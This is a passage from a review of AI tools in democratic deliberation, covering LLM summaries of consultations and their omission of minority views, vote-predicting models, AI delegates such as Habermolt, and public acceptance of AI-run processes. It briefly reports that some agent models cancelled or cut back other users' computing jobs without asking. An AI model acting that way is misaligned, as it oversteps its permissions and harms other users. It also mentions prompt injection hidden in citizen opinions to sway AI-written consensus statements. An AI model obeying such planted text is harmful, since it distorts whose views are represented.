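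Organisers have a large influence too. They typically wrote 23 opening statements, and across the conversations they rejected about 45 per cent of participants' statements. Polis does not tell participants whether the organiser accepted their statement. Rejected statements that had already received at least ten votes drew more passes than comparable accepted ones, but not clearly more disagreement. This suggests that organisers mostly removed unclear or irrelevant statements, not unpopular ones. But the same check is impossible for statements rejected before anyone had voted.

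### Mapping arguments from conversations

Votes show what people accept but not why. BCause, the platform De Liddo and colleagues use to turn meetings into argument maps, records people's reasons by sorting what they say into issues, positions and arguments. In a meeting about the town centre, "Should we ban cars?" would be an issue, "Only at weekends" a position, and "Saturday is the shops' busiest day" an argument against that position.

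Speech-recognition software first transcribes a recording. A language model trained for the task then marks the issues, positions and arguments in the transcript. A human curator reviews and corrects the result, and confirms where each contribution belongs in the online discussion.

Next, an algorithm groups similar arguments. The clustering is "fuzzy", so an argument can belong partly to several groups. For example, a point about disabled parking might count towards both access and fairness. An LLM gives each group a title and a short description, and combines the group's main points into a policy recommendation. A dashboard links the recommendation to the claims that support it and to the original passages in the transcript.

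In BCause, the curator approves the structure of the discussion before the LLM writes the recommendations, but policymakers are more likely to read the recommendations than the argument map. An analyst can use the links to check the recommendations, if someone takes the time. Readers can set the number of groups from two to eight and see how the grouping changes. A separate map places arguments by similarity of meaning, so an unusual argument remains visible even if it fits no group.

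The pilots reveal little about how accurate any of this is. Re-Imagine Europa, a think tank, used BCause to continue face-to-face citizens' dialogues online, and one map came from a workshop on sustainable food. De Liddo and colleagues do not report how many arguments the software missed or misclassified, how much the curators had to correct, or whether any recommendation affected a policy.

DemocraticReflection, a tool for live audiences, matches people's taps on its cards to a live transcript. It also drafts questions for each theme and speaker, and shows them only to the facilitator. Its pilot at a panel on AI regulation measured which cards people tapped and when. The pilot had no similar panel without the tool for comparison, so it cannot show whether the tool improved the discussion.

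### Summaries written directly by a language model

The simplest method is to give an LLM all the comments and ask for a summary. Residents can write whatever they like, and nobody has to vote or check an argument map. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well this works.

The researchers first collected 3,000 opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions. Half the questions had two sides, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone, and the rest were open-ended, such as how to improve tipping. Five LLMs then wrote 750 summaries of opinions from this collection.

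A further 4,500 people wrote down their own opinion and rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented their view, how informative and how neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. The LLM had not been given these people's opinions to summarise, so a low rating for representation could mean that nobody in the original sample shared the rater's view, rather than that the LLM had left it out.

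The researchers used these ratings to train a small model, DeliberationJudge, to predict how someone with a given opinion would rate a given summary. They then had 18 LLMs summarise sets of 10 to 300 opinions, and DeliberationJudge scored each summary against every opinion in the set. This avoids the problem with the human ratings, because each LLM had been given all the opinions its summary was scored against.

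Average scores ranged from 0.550 for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, to 0.622 for GPT-5-mini. These correspond to about 3.4 and 4.0 on the raters' five-point scale, since a rating of r converts to a score of (r + 1)/8. The larger GPT-5 scored 0.617, which is not clearly different from GPT-5-mini. Scores rose as the number of opinions increased from 10 to about 100 and then levelled off.

The newest models in the study were GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, all from 2025. They have newer successors, so the scores may understate what current models can do. The instructions were also very basic, asking for "an overall summary of the comments" without mentioning minority views.

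### Whose opinions the summaries miss

Zhu and colleagues also tested how well summaries cover minority opinions. They classed an opinion as a minority one if the person holding it said it differed from the view of most people in the country. This is simple to measure, but people are often wrong about what others think, and may believe that a common opinion is rare or a rare one is common.

For this test, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and had LLMs summarise each set of 1,000 at once. The summaries of opinions on the Trump administration's tariffs represented people who considered themselves a minority less well than everyone else, by up to 0.08, or nearly two-thirds of a point on the five-point scale. The gap was about 0.02 for the question on how AI had changed people's lives.

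The gap on tariffs was about as large as the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models, and it was in the same direction for every model tested. Zhu and colleagues think the gap was larger on tariffs because fewer people considered themselves a minority on that topic, which made minority opinions easier to overlook.

Part of such a gap may be harmless. If 900 people support a plan and 100 oppose it, a summary that gives each side space in proportion to its numbers will contain less of what a typical opponent wrote. Leaving an objection out altogether is much worse, but a summary that mentions every minority view briefly can get the same average score as one that covers half of them well and omits the rest. The measurement is also imperfect. DeliberationJudge's scores for representation correlated at only about 0.5 with people's own ratings, and if it interprets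 unusual opinions less accurately than common ones, it may exaggerate the gap.

Better instructions might help models include minority views in their summaries. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) discusses having the model first work out how common each opinion is. This can improve coverage of minority views in larger models, but smaller ones often struggle with the counting. The paper also cites evidence that a system may suppress minority views even when its summaries are similar in overall meaning to good ones, so checking for that similarity would not reliably reveal the omission.

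The order of the comments could also affect the summary if a model gives more weight to those at the beginning or end of a long text. Zhu and colleagues list sensitivity to input order among the weaknesses of LLM summaries but give no figure for it, so it is unclear how large the effect is in practice. An organiser can check for it by shuffling the comments and summarising them again.

### Asking one model to check another

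People cannot read thousands of comments to check whether a summary is fair, and a second LLM may not be a reliable substitute. Zhu and colleagues gave LLMs people's written opinions and the summaries those people had rated, then asked the LLMs to rate the summaries as those people would. The correlation with the people's actual ratings never exceeded 0.4, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For ratings of how well a summary represented someone's view, the correlation reached about 0.30 to 0.35, and very small models did much worse.

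No judge could reach a correlation of 1, because two people with the same opinion may rate a summary differently. But DeliberationJudge's average correlation of about 0.48 shows that a better result was possible than the average of about 0.20 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general-purpose LLM in that comparison. A chatbot's statement that a summary represents everyone is therefore weak evidence that it does.

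DeliberationJudge is also much faster, taking about 0.03 seconds per opinion, while most of the LLMs take more than 8 seconds. For 3,000 comments, that is a minute and a half instead of nearly seven hours. A council could use such a model to find the hundred comments that a summary seems to represent worst, and have an official read them. With a correlation of 0.48, it would miss some badly represented residents, but the official would probably find more of them than by reading a hundred comments at random.

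### Why these mistakes are hard to notice

A mistake in an AI summary of a consultation can go unnoticed because councillors read the summary without having read the comments, and the residents who would recognise the mistake may never see the summary. When a chatbot misunderstands a question, by contrast, the person who asked it sees the answer and can object. If every councillor relies on the same summary, one mistake can affect the whole council.

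Contributors often have little chance to find out what happened to their comments. *Lost in Translation* (2025) examined how three governments consulted the public on AI policy and found that none was truly responsive to people's concerns. Colombia's government said citizens' comments had improved its AI roadmap, but it published the final version six days after the consultation closed. That version kept the draft's structure and content and did not indicate what the comments had changed.

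People may not return even to an open platform. In the Polis conversations that Gelauff studied, only about 8.5 per cent of participants returned for a second session. The true figure may be higher, because Polis can't always identify returning participants, but most contributors probably never saw the final map on the platform.

### Ways to catch them

One remedy is to link every claim in a summary to its source. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues, 2026) presents VoicesView, a tool that does this for public comments at council meetings in Ann Arbor and Seattle. When a user picks an issue, the software retrieves ten relevant comments, and an LLM summarises them, citing a comment for every claim. Clicking a citation opens the comment's full text and plays the video from when the person starts speaking. The video is useful because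 speech-recognition software makes mistakes, and earlier research found substantially more of them for Black speakers than for White speakers.

The study surveyed 72 residents before they used VoicesView and again at least two days later. The share who felt their voice was heard in local government rose from 28 to 46 per cent, and the share who knew their city's rules on public comment rose from 53 to 74 per cent. The share who believed that commenters can influence the council barely changed, from 49 to 51 per cent. Yan and colleagues had expected this because VoicesView does not show how the council voted.

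The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may come from taking part in a study or answering the same questions twice. No one used a version of the tool without links, so it is unclear whether the links caused the improvement. More participants felt heard after using the tool, even though it had only shown them what other people said. A summary might therefore make residents feel represented even if it leaves out what they think.

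Readers can follow a summary's citations to check whether the LLM invented or distorted a claim, but the citations don't show them which comments the summary omits. VoicesView had 647 usable comments for Ann Arbor and summarised ten at a time, so the choice of those ten matters at least as much as the wording. Only 49 per cent of the comments retrieved by its first search method were relevant. The developers raised this to 84 per cent by having a language model write an imaginary comment on the issue and searching for real comments that resembled it, but ten relevant comments can still be one-sided.

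Contributors can notice omissions more easily, because each knows what they wrote. A council could send everyone a draft summary and ask whether it represents them, which would take each resident a few minutes. The best evidence that this might work comes from the Habermas Machine, whose statements gave minorities more weight after group members criticised the first draft. But each group had only five people, who were already taking part in an experiment. In a large consultation, few people may reply, and those who do may not be the ones the summary misrepresents.

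Tessler and colleagues propose working in stages, which would make checking a smaller job because residents would first check a statement drawn from only ten people. They also suggest using AI to criticise the summary, citing a 2022 study in which AI-written criticisms helped people find more flaws in summaries. They have not tested this in a large public deliberation.

A third possibility is to produce several summaries and compare them. Running the same model again may add little, because when Zhu and colleagues had each model summarise every set of opinions three times, the average scores were very stable. Using another company's model may not help much either, because its summary could leave out the same people. Every model they tested represented people who considered themselves a minority less well than everyone else.

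Varying the method may be more useful. Gelauff cites a 2024 randomised trial by Venkat with a nationally representative sample. Participants felt better represented by a summary based on social choice theory, the study of voting rules, than by the one from Polis. A council could also ask for a separate summary of each group on an opinion map, which would guarantee some space to every group the software had found. The shopkeepers in the earlier example would benefit only if the software had identified them as a group, so somebody would still have to read the comments that didn't fit any group.

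## AI that predicts votes or speaks for citizens

A summary starts from what residents wrote about the question at hand, though it may leave some of it out. Some researchers want AI to estimate how people would judge a text they have never seen, or to take part in a discussion in their place. The Habermas Machine does this to a small extent, because its reward model predicts how group members would rank draft statements, but its users then read the finalist statements and vote themselves. When a prediction replaces a person's vote, nobody corrects it unless that person checks it.

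### A slate that gives every view its share

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, designed a procedure that produces several statements instead of one compromise. Together they form a slate. The statements may contradict one another, and each stands for an equal share of the population. An LLM does two jobs, which the researchers call queries:

- The discriminative query, DISC(i, α), predicts the rating that person i would give statement α.
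- The generative query, GEN(S, r), writes the statement with the highest possible r-th best rating among a set of people S. With r = 5, it tries to please the statement's fifth most favourable reader as much as possible.

With n people and k statements, each statement must represent n/k people. The procedure generates a statement with GEN(S, n/k), removes the n/k people who would rate it highest according to DISC, and repeats with the remaining people.

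Suppose ten residents need two statements about their town centre, each representing five of them. To keep the example small, we limit the LLM to four statements it could write. The table shows how residents would rate each one from 0 to 6.

| Statement | Residents 1–5 | Resident 6 | Residents 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: close the centre to cars | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| B: close it at weekends only | 3 | 3 | 3 |
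| C: leave it as it is | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| D: leave it open but widen the pavements | 2 | 4 | 5 |

In the first round, the fifth-highest rating is 6 for A, 3 for B, 1 for C and 4 for D, so the procedure picks A and removes residents 1 to 5. Five people remain, so the fifth-highest rating is now the lowest: 0 for A, 3 for B, 1 for C and 4 for D. The procedure picks D. Residents 7 to 10 prefer C to D, but there are only four of them and a statement needs five residents.

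Fish and colleagues prove that, if the LLM answers both queries perfectly, the slate always satisfies a standard they call balanced justified representation. In plain words, if a group is large enough to deserve a statement and its members could all agree on one, the slate must not leave every one of them with something worse. More precisely, it must be possible to assign each person i to a statement ω(i) on the slate, with equal numbers per statement, so that no group S, statement α and rating θ meet all three of these conditions:

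|S| ≥ n/k

u_i(α) ≥ θ for everyone in S

u_i(ω(i)) < θ for everyone in S

Here u_i(α) is person i's rating of α. A slate of A and B would fail, because residents 6 to 10 would all give D at least 4 and none of them gives A or B more than 3. But the standard is fairly weak. If resident 6 rated B at 4 instead of 3, the slate would pass, even though residents 7 to 10 would still be two points worse off than with D.

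### What the guarantee needs from the predictions

One bad prediction can break the guarantee. If the LLM predicts that resident 10 will give D a 2 instead of a 5, D's lowest predicted rating falls below B's, and the procedure returns A and B. Five residents then lose the statement they were entitled to, and the output doesn't show the mistake.

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, worked out how much the guarantee weakens as the LLM's errors grow. If predicted ratings are off by at most β points and the LLM's statements fall at most δ points short of the best possible ones, a group can end up as much as 2β + δ points below the level it was promised. On a scale from 0 to 6, an error of three points in the predicted ratings is therefore enough to make the guarantee meaningless. The researchers prove that no procedure can do better in the worst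 case, but in simulations with random errors, their procedure did much better than this worst case.

Fish and colleagues measured GPT-4o's prediction errors in a survey on abortion policy. They asked 100 US residents to explain their views and rate five example statements on a seven-point scale, then had the model predict each rating from the person's other answers. Its predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. When two ratings differed, it ordered them correctly 86.7 per cent of the time. The formal guarantee depends on the largest error, which was greater than the average.

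The researchers tested the finished slate with real ratings rather than predicted ones. A fresh sample of 100 people rated the five statements, and the researchers matched 20 people to each statement to make the ratings as high as possible. Of the 100, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. For a slate that GPT-4o wrote from a single instruction, the corresponding numbers were 78 and three. The careful procedure therefore seems to have added a little accuracy, along with a reason to trust the result. Abortion is also a favourable topic, because most Americans have heard the main positions many times. Views on a new traffic plan may be harder to sort.

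For important decisions, Fish and colleagues propose a "trust, but verify" approach, in which participants would vote on one another's statements as well as on the AI's slate. The organisers would adopt the slate only if no participant's statement revealed a group that the slate had left out. People would again check the AI's predictions, which would take some of their time.

### How well models predict one person's views

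The most detailed evidence comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The researchers have since updated the study with Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions, and the participants also filled in surveys. The model then predicted their answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, without seeing those answers.

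| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographics, such as age, race and party | 60.4% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions based on demographics were hardly more accurate than giving everybody the same answer. With the interview and surveys, the model closed about two-thirds of the gap between that crude guess and people's consistency with their own answers. This is a real achievement, but the model still got more than one question in four wrong.

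Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) reported less encouraging results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built "digital twins" of people from their answers to more than 500 questions, then compared each twin with its human in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. The correlation between twins and humans averaged only 0.20, compared with about 0.15 for twins built from demographics alone, and was lower on political questions. Most of this work used GPT-4.1, but newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did not do much better.

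Park and colleagues counted matching answers, while Peng and colleagues tested whether a twin could predict which people would score higher on a given question. The questions also differed. Peng's studies often put people in unfamiliar situations, whereas people's survey answers about politics and religion are a good guide to their other answers on those topics. A vote on closing a particular street is probably more like those unfamiliar situations.

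AI can at least predict political choices more accurately than party labels alone. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used an experiment from Brazil's 2022 presidential election, in which volunteers chose between pairs of policies from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. Six language models, all now old, learned from some of the choices and predicted others. They were more accurate than a rule assuming that left-wing and right-wing voters always back their own candidate's proposals. An agent that has learned its user's preferences could therefore register support for one of a party's policies and opposition to another, which a vote for the party cannot do.

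### Whose views the models get wrong

A model's average accuracy is a poor guide to whether its predicted votes would produce the right winner. Suppose 55 per cent of a town supports a car ban. If a model predicts supporters and opponents equally well, at 73 per cent, it will predict 52 per cent support and get the result right. If it is right about 65 per cent of supporters and 80 per cent of opponents, its overall accuracy is still about 72 per cent, but it will predict 45 per cent support and the ban will lose. A larger town would not help, because the model would still misclassify more supporters than opponents.

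Peng and colleagues found that digital twins were less accurate for people with less education or lower incomes, and for those whose political views were not moderate. In Park's study, richer information reduced most gaps of this kind. With demographics alone, accuracy differed by 6.9 percentage points between the best- and worst-predicted education groups. With interviews and surveys, the difference was 2.7 points, no larger than the difference in how consistently those groups answered the same questions twice. Only the gap by religious attendance grew, from 2.7 to 3.9 points. Interviewing each person at length therefore seems to be the remedy for unequal accuracy, but the people whom models predict worst may also have the least time for interviews.

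Even with the richest information, the simulations also overstated how closely people's attitudes follow their ideology. The average correlation between the two was 0.26 for real people, 0.57 for simulations based on demographics, and 0.38 for those based on interviews and surveys. A council that consulted simulated citizens would therefore think its town was more divided than it is.

A model that gives voting advice can also have blind spots. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) had Gemini recommend a party to 6,022 respondents in a German election survey, based on their policy preferences and priorities. The advice was most helpful in matching people with a party close to their views when they had little political interest or formal education. But Gemini hardly ever recommended two smaller parties, Die Linke and the BSW. If millions of personal agents had the same blind spot, those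 parties could lose votes even if every agent represented its user's policy preferences accurately.

### Agents that deliberate for their users

Besides predicting ratings, an AI delegate, or agent, decides which discussions to join and what to propose in them. Habermolt, a public platform launched by researchers, lets people try such agents. The user begins with an interview, and the agent records what it learns in a text file called its memory.

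1. At intervals the user chooses, the agent looks through the open deliberations and joins those on which it has enough in memory to go by.
2. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf. The user need not be present or even know about it.
3. It reads the other agents' opinions, can propose a common statement if it finds an important position missing, and ranks all the proposals.
4. The Schulze method, the voting rule used in the Habermas Machine, picks the winner. When a new proposal arrives, the platform puts it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents return to it.

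The agents never argue with one another directly. Users can also send their agent to a particular deliberation, and it interviews them about the topic first. They can edit its memory, opinions, rankings and proposals at any time, and the platform then recalculates the result. A weekly email shows each user the recent action by their agent that another AI rates as most likely to misrepresent them.

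By May 2026 the platform had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents, according to *Habermolt*. Opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike (average similarity 0.745) than those they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic (0.649). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. Agents with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions. The similarity looks like homogenisation, with the model giving its own usual answer when it knows little about the user. But only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and users who complete an interview may already have more unusual views.

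Of the 91 users whose agents ran on the platform, only eight had ever used their right to correct an opinion. The researchers did not ask users whether the opinions were accurate, so it is unclear whether the others were content or never looked. Corrections apply only to an agent's future contributions. Users have to find and change each past one by hand, which takes more work the more the agent has contributed.

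AI delegates did better in a study where people were present to watch them. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested three ways for 746 Americans to help divide a budget among AI safety priorities. People joined a text discussion themselves, had an agent interview them and then speak for them, or gave their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for joining the discussion, 6.9 for using an agent and 6.1 for the single AI. People rated the first two about equally fair. Most felt that their agent had represented them accurately, though one complained that their agent had been "steamrolled".

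All the other discussants were AI agents playing invented people, so participants were comparing two ways of dealing with machines. Some found it hard to keep up with the AI discussants. When the researchers asked how an agent would compare with a discussion among humans, opinion split evenly.

The same researchers ran almost 6,000 discussions among agents alone to see what gave an agent influence. Agents got a budget closer to their user's wishes if they were instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state preferences in numbers. They also did better if they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 rather than one of the four other models. Giving people equal numbers of agents therefore does not guarantee them equal influence. A resident who knows how to instruct an agent, or can pay for a better one, would have an advantage that the rule of one person, one vote was meant to prevent.

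People can also seek influence more crudely through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions to the AI inside an apparently ordinary opinion. Gudiño-Rosero found that its effect on AI-written consensus statements depended on how opinion was divided and on the rhetoric used. Attackers can try it on every agent that reads other people's contributions.

### When everyone has a separate agent

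Even honest, accurate agents may produce a poor result together. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents, one per user, with a single coordinating agent that served everyone, using 77 invented scenarios in four settings where users had to share something scarce. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5 when the agents in a team could message one another.

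| Task | Measure | One agent for all | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Finishing software changes before a deadline | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Fitting urgent patients into a full clinic, with details spread over several calls | Patients booked in time and displaced patients rebooked | 85% | 70% |

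In the fourth setting, agents placed group orders and bookings, and one user had a special request. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

The transcripts suggest several causes. In the computing task, more agents did nothing in larger teams. Among Claude Sonnet 5 agents, the share that acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. In the group orders, someone had nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent ordered before the message reached it. Some models also cancelled or cut back other users' computing jobs without asking.

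Better procedures closed much of the gap between the teams and the coordinator. When the clinic agents had clear instructions about booking urgent patients and acting on information from relatives, the Opus 5 teams' success rate across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the coordinator's 84.3. In the computing task, a lead agent told to rank jobs by value helped teams of four and eight beat the coordinator. The teams' problems therefore came more from a lack of rules for working together than from having separate agents.

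None of these scenarios was political, so the comparison applies only partly. Paliskara and colleagues could score the computing task because they had decided in advance what each job was worth. In a town, residents disagree about what each request is worth, and a coordinator that settled the disagreement would be governing. The results apply most directly to agents that bargain over a shared budget or a limited number of parking permits, and less to Habermolt, where agents only submit proposals and rankings and a fixed rule determines the outcome. They suggest that a council of agents would need procedures that human councils have, such as an agenda and a rule against closing an item before hearing from those affected.

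Agents built on the same model can also make the same mistake at once. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 GPT agents choose between two roads. When one added sentence warned the agents that others might follow a routing tip, they crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty, and the average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes. In groups of 15 agents and five people, the people took the emptier road and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80. These correlated errors delayed whoever had delegated the choice to an agent.

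### Whether a citizen can delegate deliberation

The case for AI delegates starts with saving people's attention, which no other tool in this field does. If 10 per cent of France, about 6.7 million people, deliberated, as Landemore suggests, even a day and a half each would take about ten million days in total. Interviewing the same people for two hours each would take about 1.7 million eight-hour days, and their agents could use the interviews on many questions. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) similarly argues that agents that know their users' preferences could make government more broadly democratic, although people might not want AI to replace their participation altogether. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes modelling in which artificial delegates brought results into line with those under full turnout, but it also warns that delegating can make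 people behave more selfishly.

Without an agent, people who work nights or look after small children usually don't take part at all. Everyone also already delegates to elected politicians, who know far less about each voter than an agent would after two hours with that voter. An error rate of one in four looks less damning when compared with these alternatives.

The case against delegates is that deliberation is supposed to change the people who take part. Citizens learn what a plan involves and how it would affect their neighbours, and they sometimes give up demands they can no longer defend. If a delegate holds to what its user said in the interview, the discussion adds nothing to a count of the interviews. If it changes position when it meets a good argument, it is guessing what its user would have thought after a conversation the user never had. *Habermolt* cites a proposal by Jarrett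 and co-authors that a delegate should reach the same collective outcome as the person would have. That is the right standard, but the accuracy figures from Park and Peng do not test it, because they compare predictions with what people thought without deliberating. Researchers could test it in a Deliberative Poll by having agents predict participants' final opinions from interviews held before the event.

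Anthis's experiment offers some evidence on how much less people change their views when they delegate discussion to an agent. People's own budget allocations moved by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they joined the discussion themselves and 13.9 when their agent did. The difference was small, though part of both figures is probably ordinary inconsistency, since no group answered twice without a discussion in between. These participants had also just been interviewed, and they rated the process while it ran. The small difference fits Goodin and Niemeyer's earlier finding that members of citizens' juries changed their minds more while informing themselves than while debating. A Habermolt user whose agent acts from memory gets neither the information nor the debate.

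When agents deliberate for people, the people miss the chance to change their own views, which matters most when the decision needs their cooperation afterwards. If agents agree on a compromise about the town centre, the shopkeepers they spoke for have not heard the reasons for it and may reject it. Delegates seem easier to defend for work that comes before a decision, such as finding out which of forty proposals deserve a citizens' assembly's time, and for small questions on which most people would otherwise have no say. On larger questions, an agent could show its user the strongest argument it found against their view and ask for a response before it votes. This would take the user a few minutes and give the agent more recent information than an old interview.

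## Whether people accept decisions made with AI support

Perceived legitimacy is whether people regard a decision as rightfully made, which a survey can measure. Normative legitimacy is whether the process deserves their acceptance, which depends on how it treated them and what they could do about its mistakes. If shopkeepers' AI agents agreed to a compromise without them, the shopkeepers might refuse to accept it, and the compromise would lack perceived legitimacy. They might also be right to refuse, in which case it would lack normative legitimacy too.

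People may reject an accurate process, or trust it without good reason. If an AI summarised 3,000 comments on a car ban without error, residents might still reject the result because they did not want a machine reading what they wrote. Or they might trust the summary even though the council gave them no way to check it. In that case they would have trusted an inaccurate summary just as much, so their trust does not show that the process deserved it.

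Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, name four external conditions for people to accept a democratic process's decisions. The public has to know about the process, regard it as legitimate and be willing to take part, and there must be effective ways to hold someone accountable. They wrote their framework for decisions about AI, but its scale of how much power the public has also fits a town council. At the lowest level, citizens' conclusions only inform the authority. At the next, the authority has to carry them out unless it uses a set procedure to amend or veto them, and at the third they are binding. A mistake in an AI summary becomes more serious at each level, because the authority has less power to stop it.

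The people who take part in a process are also a small share of those affected by the result, so their approval is weak evidence of what everyone else thinks. Germann et al. (2022), in *Scaling Up*, pointed out that almost all research on citizens' assemblies and similar bodies had studied only the participants.

### The AI penalty

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, studied how people react to the use of AI in online deliberation before they take part. In February 2025 they ran a preregistered survey of 1,850 adults in Germany, with quotas for age, gender, region and education. They wrote short descriptions of twelve tasks in a deliberation, such as summarising contributions, checking facts, translating and selecting participants. Each respondent read six descriptions, with the task assigned to AI in three, chosen at random, and to people in the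 other three. After each one, respondents rated on a seven-point scale how interested they would be in taking part. They also rated the quality they expected, including whether the discussion would be fair and whether they would trust it.

Attributing a task to AI lowered people's interest in taking part by 0.30 points and the quality they expected by 0.29. The share willing to take part fell from 47.4 to 40.0 per cent, and the share expecting good quality from 56.9 to 47.5 per cent. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this the "AI penalty". The effect is small by the usual conventions, at about 0.15 standard deviations for interest and 0.22 for quality, but organisers might notice it. If stated interest translated directly into attendance, a town that could fill a human-run assembly with 1,000 invitations would need about 1,185 for an AI-run one.

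Respondents were especially reluctant to have AI process information and arguments, the use researchers tend to find most promising. They rated AI fact-checking about the same as human fact-checking. Of the 761 people who showed little or no interest in at least one AI-run format, 45 per cent mentioned distrust or fear of AI, and 13 per cent said they preferred dealing with people.

AI formats attracted less interest than human ones, especially among people who saw greater risks in AI. The gap widened by 0.13 points with each extra point on a scale of perceived risk. For an otherwise typical person, it would be about 0.56 if they rated the risks two points above average, and 0.04 if they rated them two points below. The gap was also smaller among people who saw more benefits in AI, and among those who thought it could develop human traits such as a sense of humour. Attitudes to technology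 in general made no detectable difference.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn that this could create a new "deliberative divide", a gap in participation that follows people's attitudes to AI rather than their education or social background. Sending more invitations would bring in enough participants but would not close the divide. How much the divide matters probably depends on the topic. People who distrust AI may hold much the same range of views on a car ban as everyone else, but an AI-run assembly on AI regulation would lose many of the people whose objections matter most. Organisers could set a quota for attitudes to AI, as they already do for age and region.

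The experiment measured reactions to a sentence or two, and nobody received a real invitation. Each respondent also saw both AI and human versions, which may have drawn more attention to the difference than a real invitation would.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also ran the closest check in other countries, *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026). They asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom about a political campaign that would contact them through either a person or a chatbot. In both countries, people judged the chatbot less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom to form their own opinions, and they thought worse of the organisation behind it. The AI penalty appeared on every measure except willingness to take part, one of six, which had fallen in Germany. The dislike therefore seems to extend beyond Germany, but its effect on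 participation is less certain. Campaigning also differs from facilitating a discussion, so this is only a partial replication.

### Losers' consent

Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for people's willingness to accept a decision as legitimate when they did not get the outcome they wanted. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could strengthen this consent by letting the losers hear from people with other views. They recruited 181 people in the United States through an online platform and asked them to vote on three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and a strong priority for domestic job applicants over foreign ones.

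The experiment had a 2×2 design, so participants received an AI interview, a display of other people's experiences, both or neither. In the interview, a voice-based AI asked participants about their lives, work and views for about 45 minutes. The display was a map of people who had given such interviews, and an LLM placed each person by their predicted support for the proposal and the relevance of their experiences. Participants who saw the map had to open three profiles, one each from people with low, medium and high predicted support. Each profile included a short biography and recordings of the person speaking. All participants then learned that the decision had gone against them.

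| What participants reported | Effect of the display, in standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the topics | 0.93 | below 0.001 |
| Understanding how the decision came about | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| Trust in the outcome | 0.71 | below 0.001 |
| Willingness to abide by it | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Feeling that their input mattered | 0.29 | 0.06 |

People who saw the display also rated the other participants as more rational and more worthy of respect, but they were not clearly more curious about them or more willing to engage with them. In a follow-up interview, one participant doubted that a conversation with opponents would end well for either side. Support for the policies hardly changed, so the display did not increase acceptance by persuading the losing side to support them.

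The interview made people feel more heard (0.51) but had little effect on most other measures. It also seems to have weakened the effect of the display. The table's figures apply to people who had not been interviewed. Among interviewees, the display's effect on trust was 0.53 smaller, at only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewees felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. A council could run into the same problem if it asks residents for a lot of their time and then decides against them.

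The experiment also compared the display with a weak alternative, in which people voted and then read that they had lost, with a brief justification. Some of those who saw the display said they valued being able to see how others had voted, which a council could publish without AI. The experiment did not separate the effect of seeing the votes from the effect of the recordings, or compare the AI's choice of recordings with a person's.

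Fulay and colleagues fixed the result in advance. They always reported a loss, because people examine a process most critically when it goes against them, and they chose the profiles on the map to match. Supporters of the higher minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and opponents saw the reverse. This was a sensible way to study losing, but the display increased trust in results that no real vote had produced, which illustrates how perceived and normative legitimacy can differ. One participant was right to wonder whether the percentages were real, but stopped wondering after hearing their own recording convinced them, correctly, that the profiles were genuine.

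Losing also had no real consequences for the participants, since no employer was going to change a wage or a hiring policy, and this made it much easier to say they would abide by the decision. They answered the questions straight after the session. With only 42 to 48 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large effects. Willingness to abide by the decision is the measure closest to losers' consent in practice, and its increase fell just short of the usual standard of evidence.

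### Reluctance before use and satisfaction afterwards

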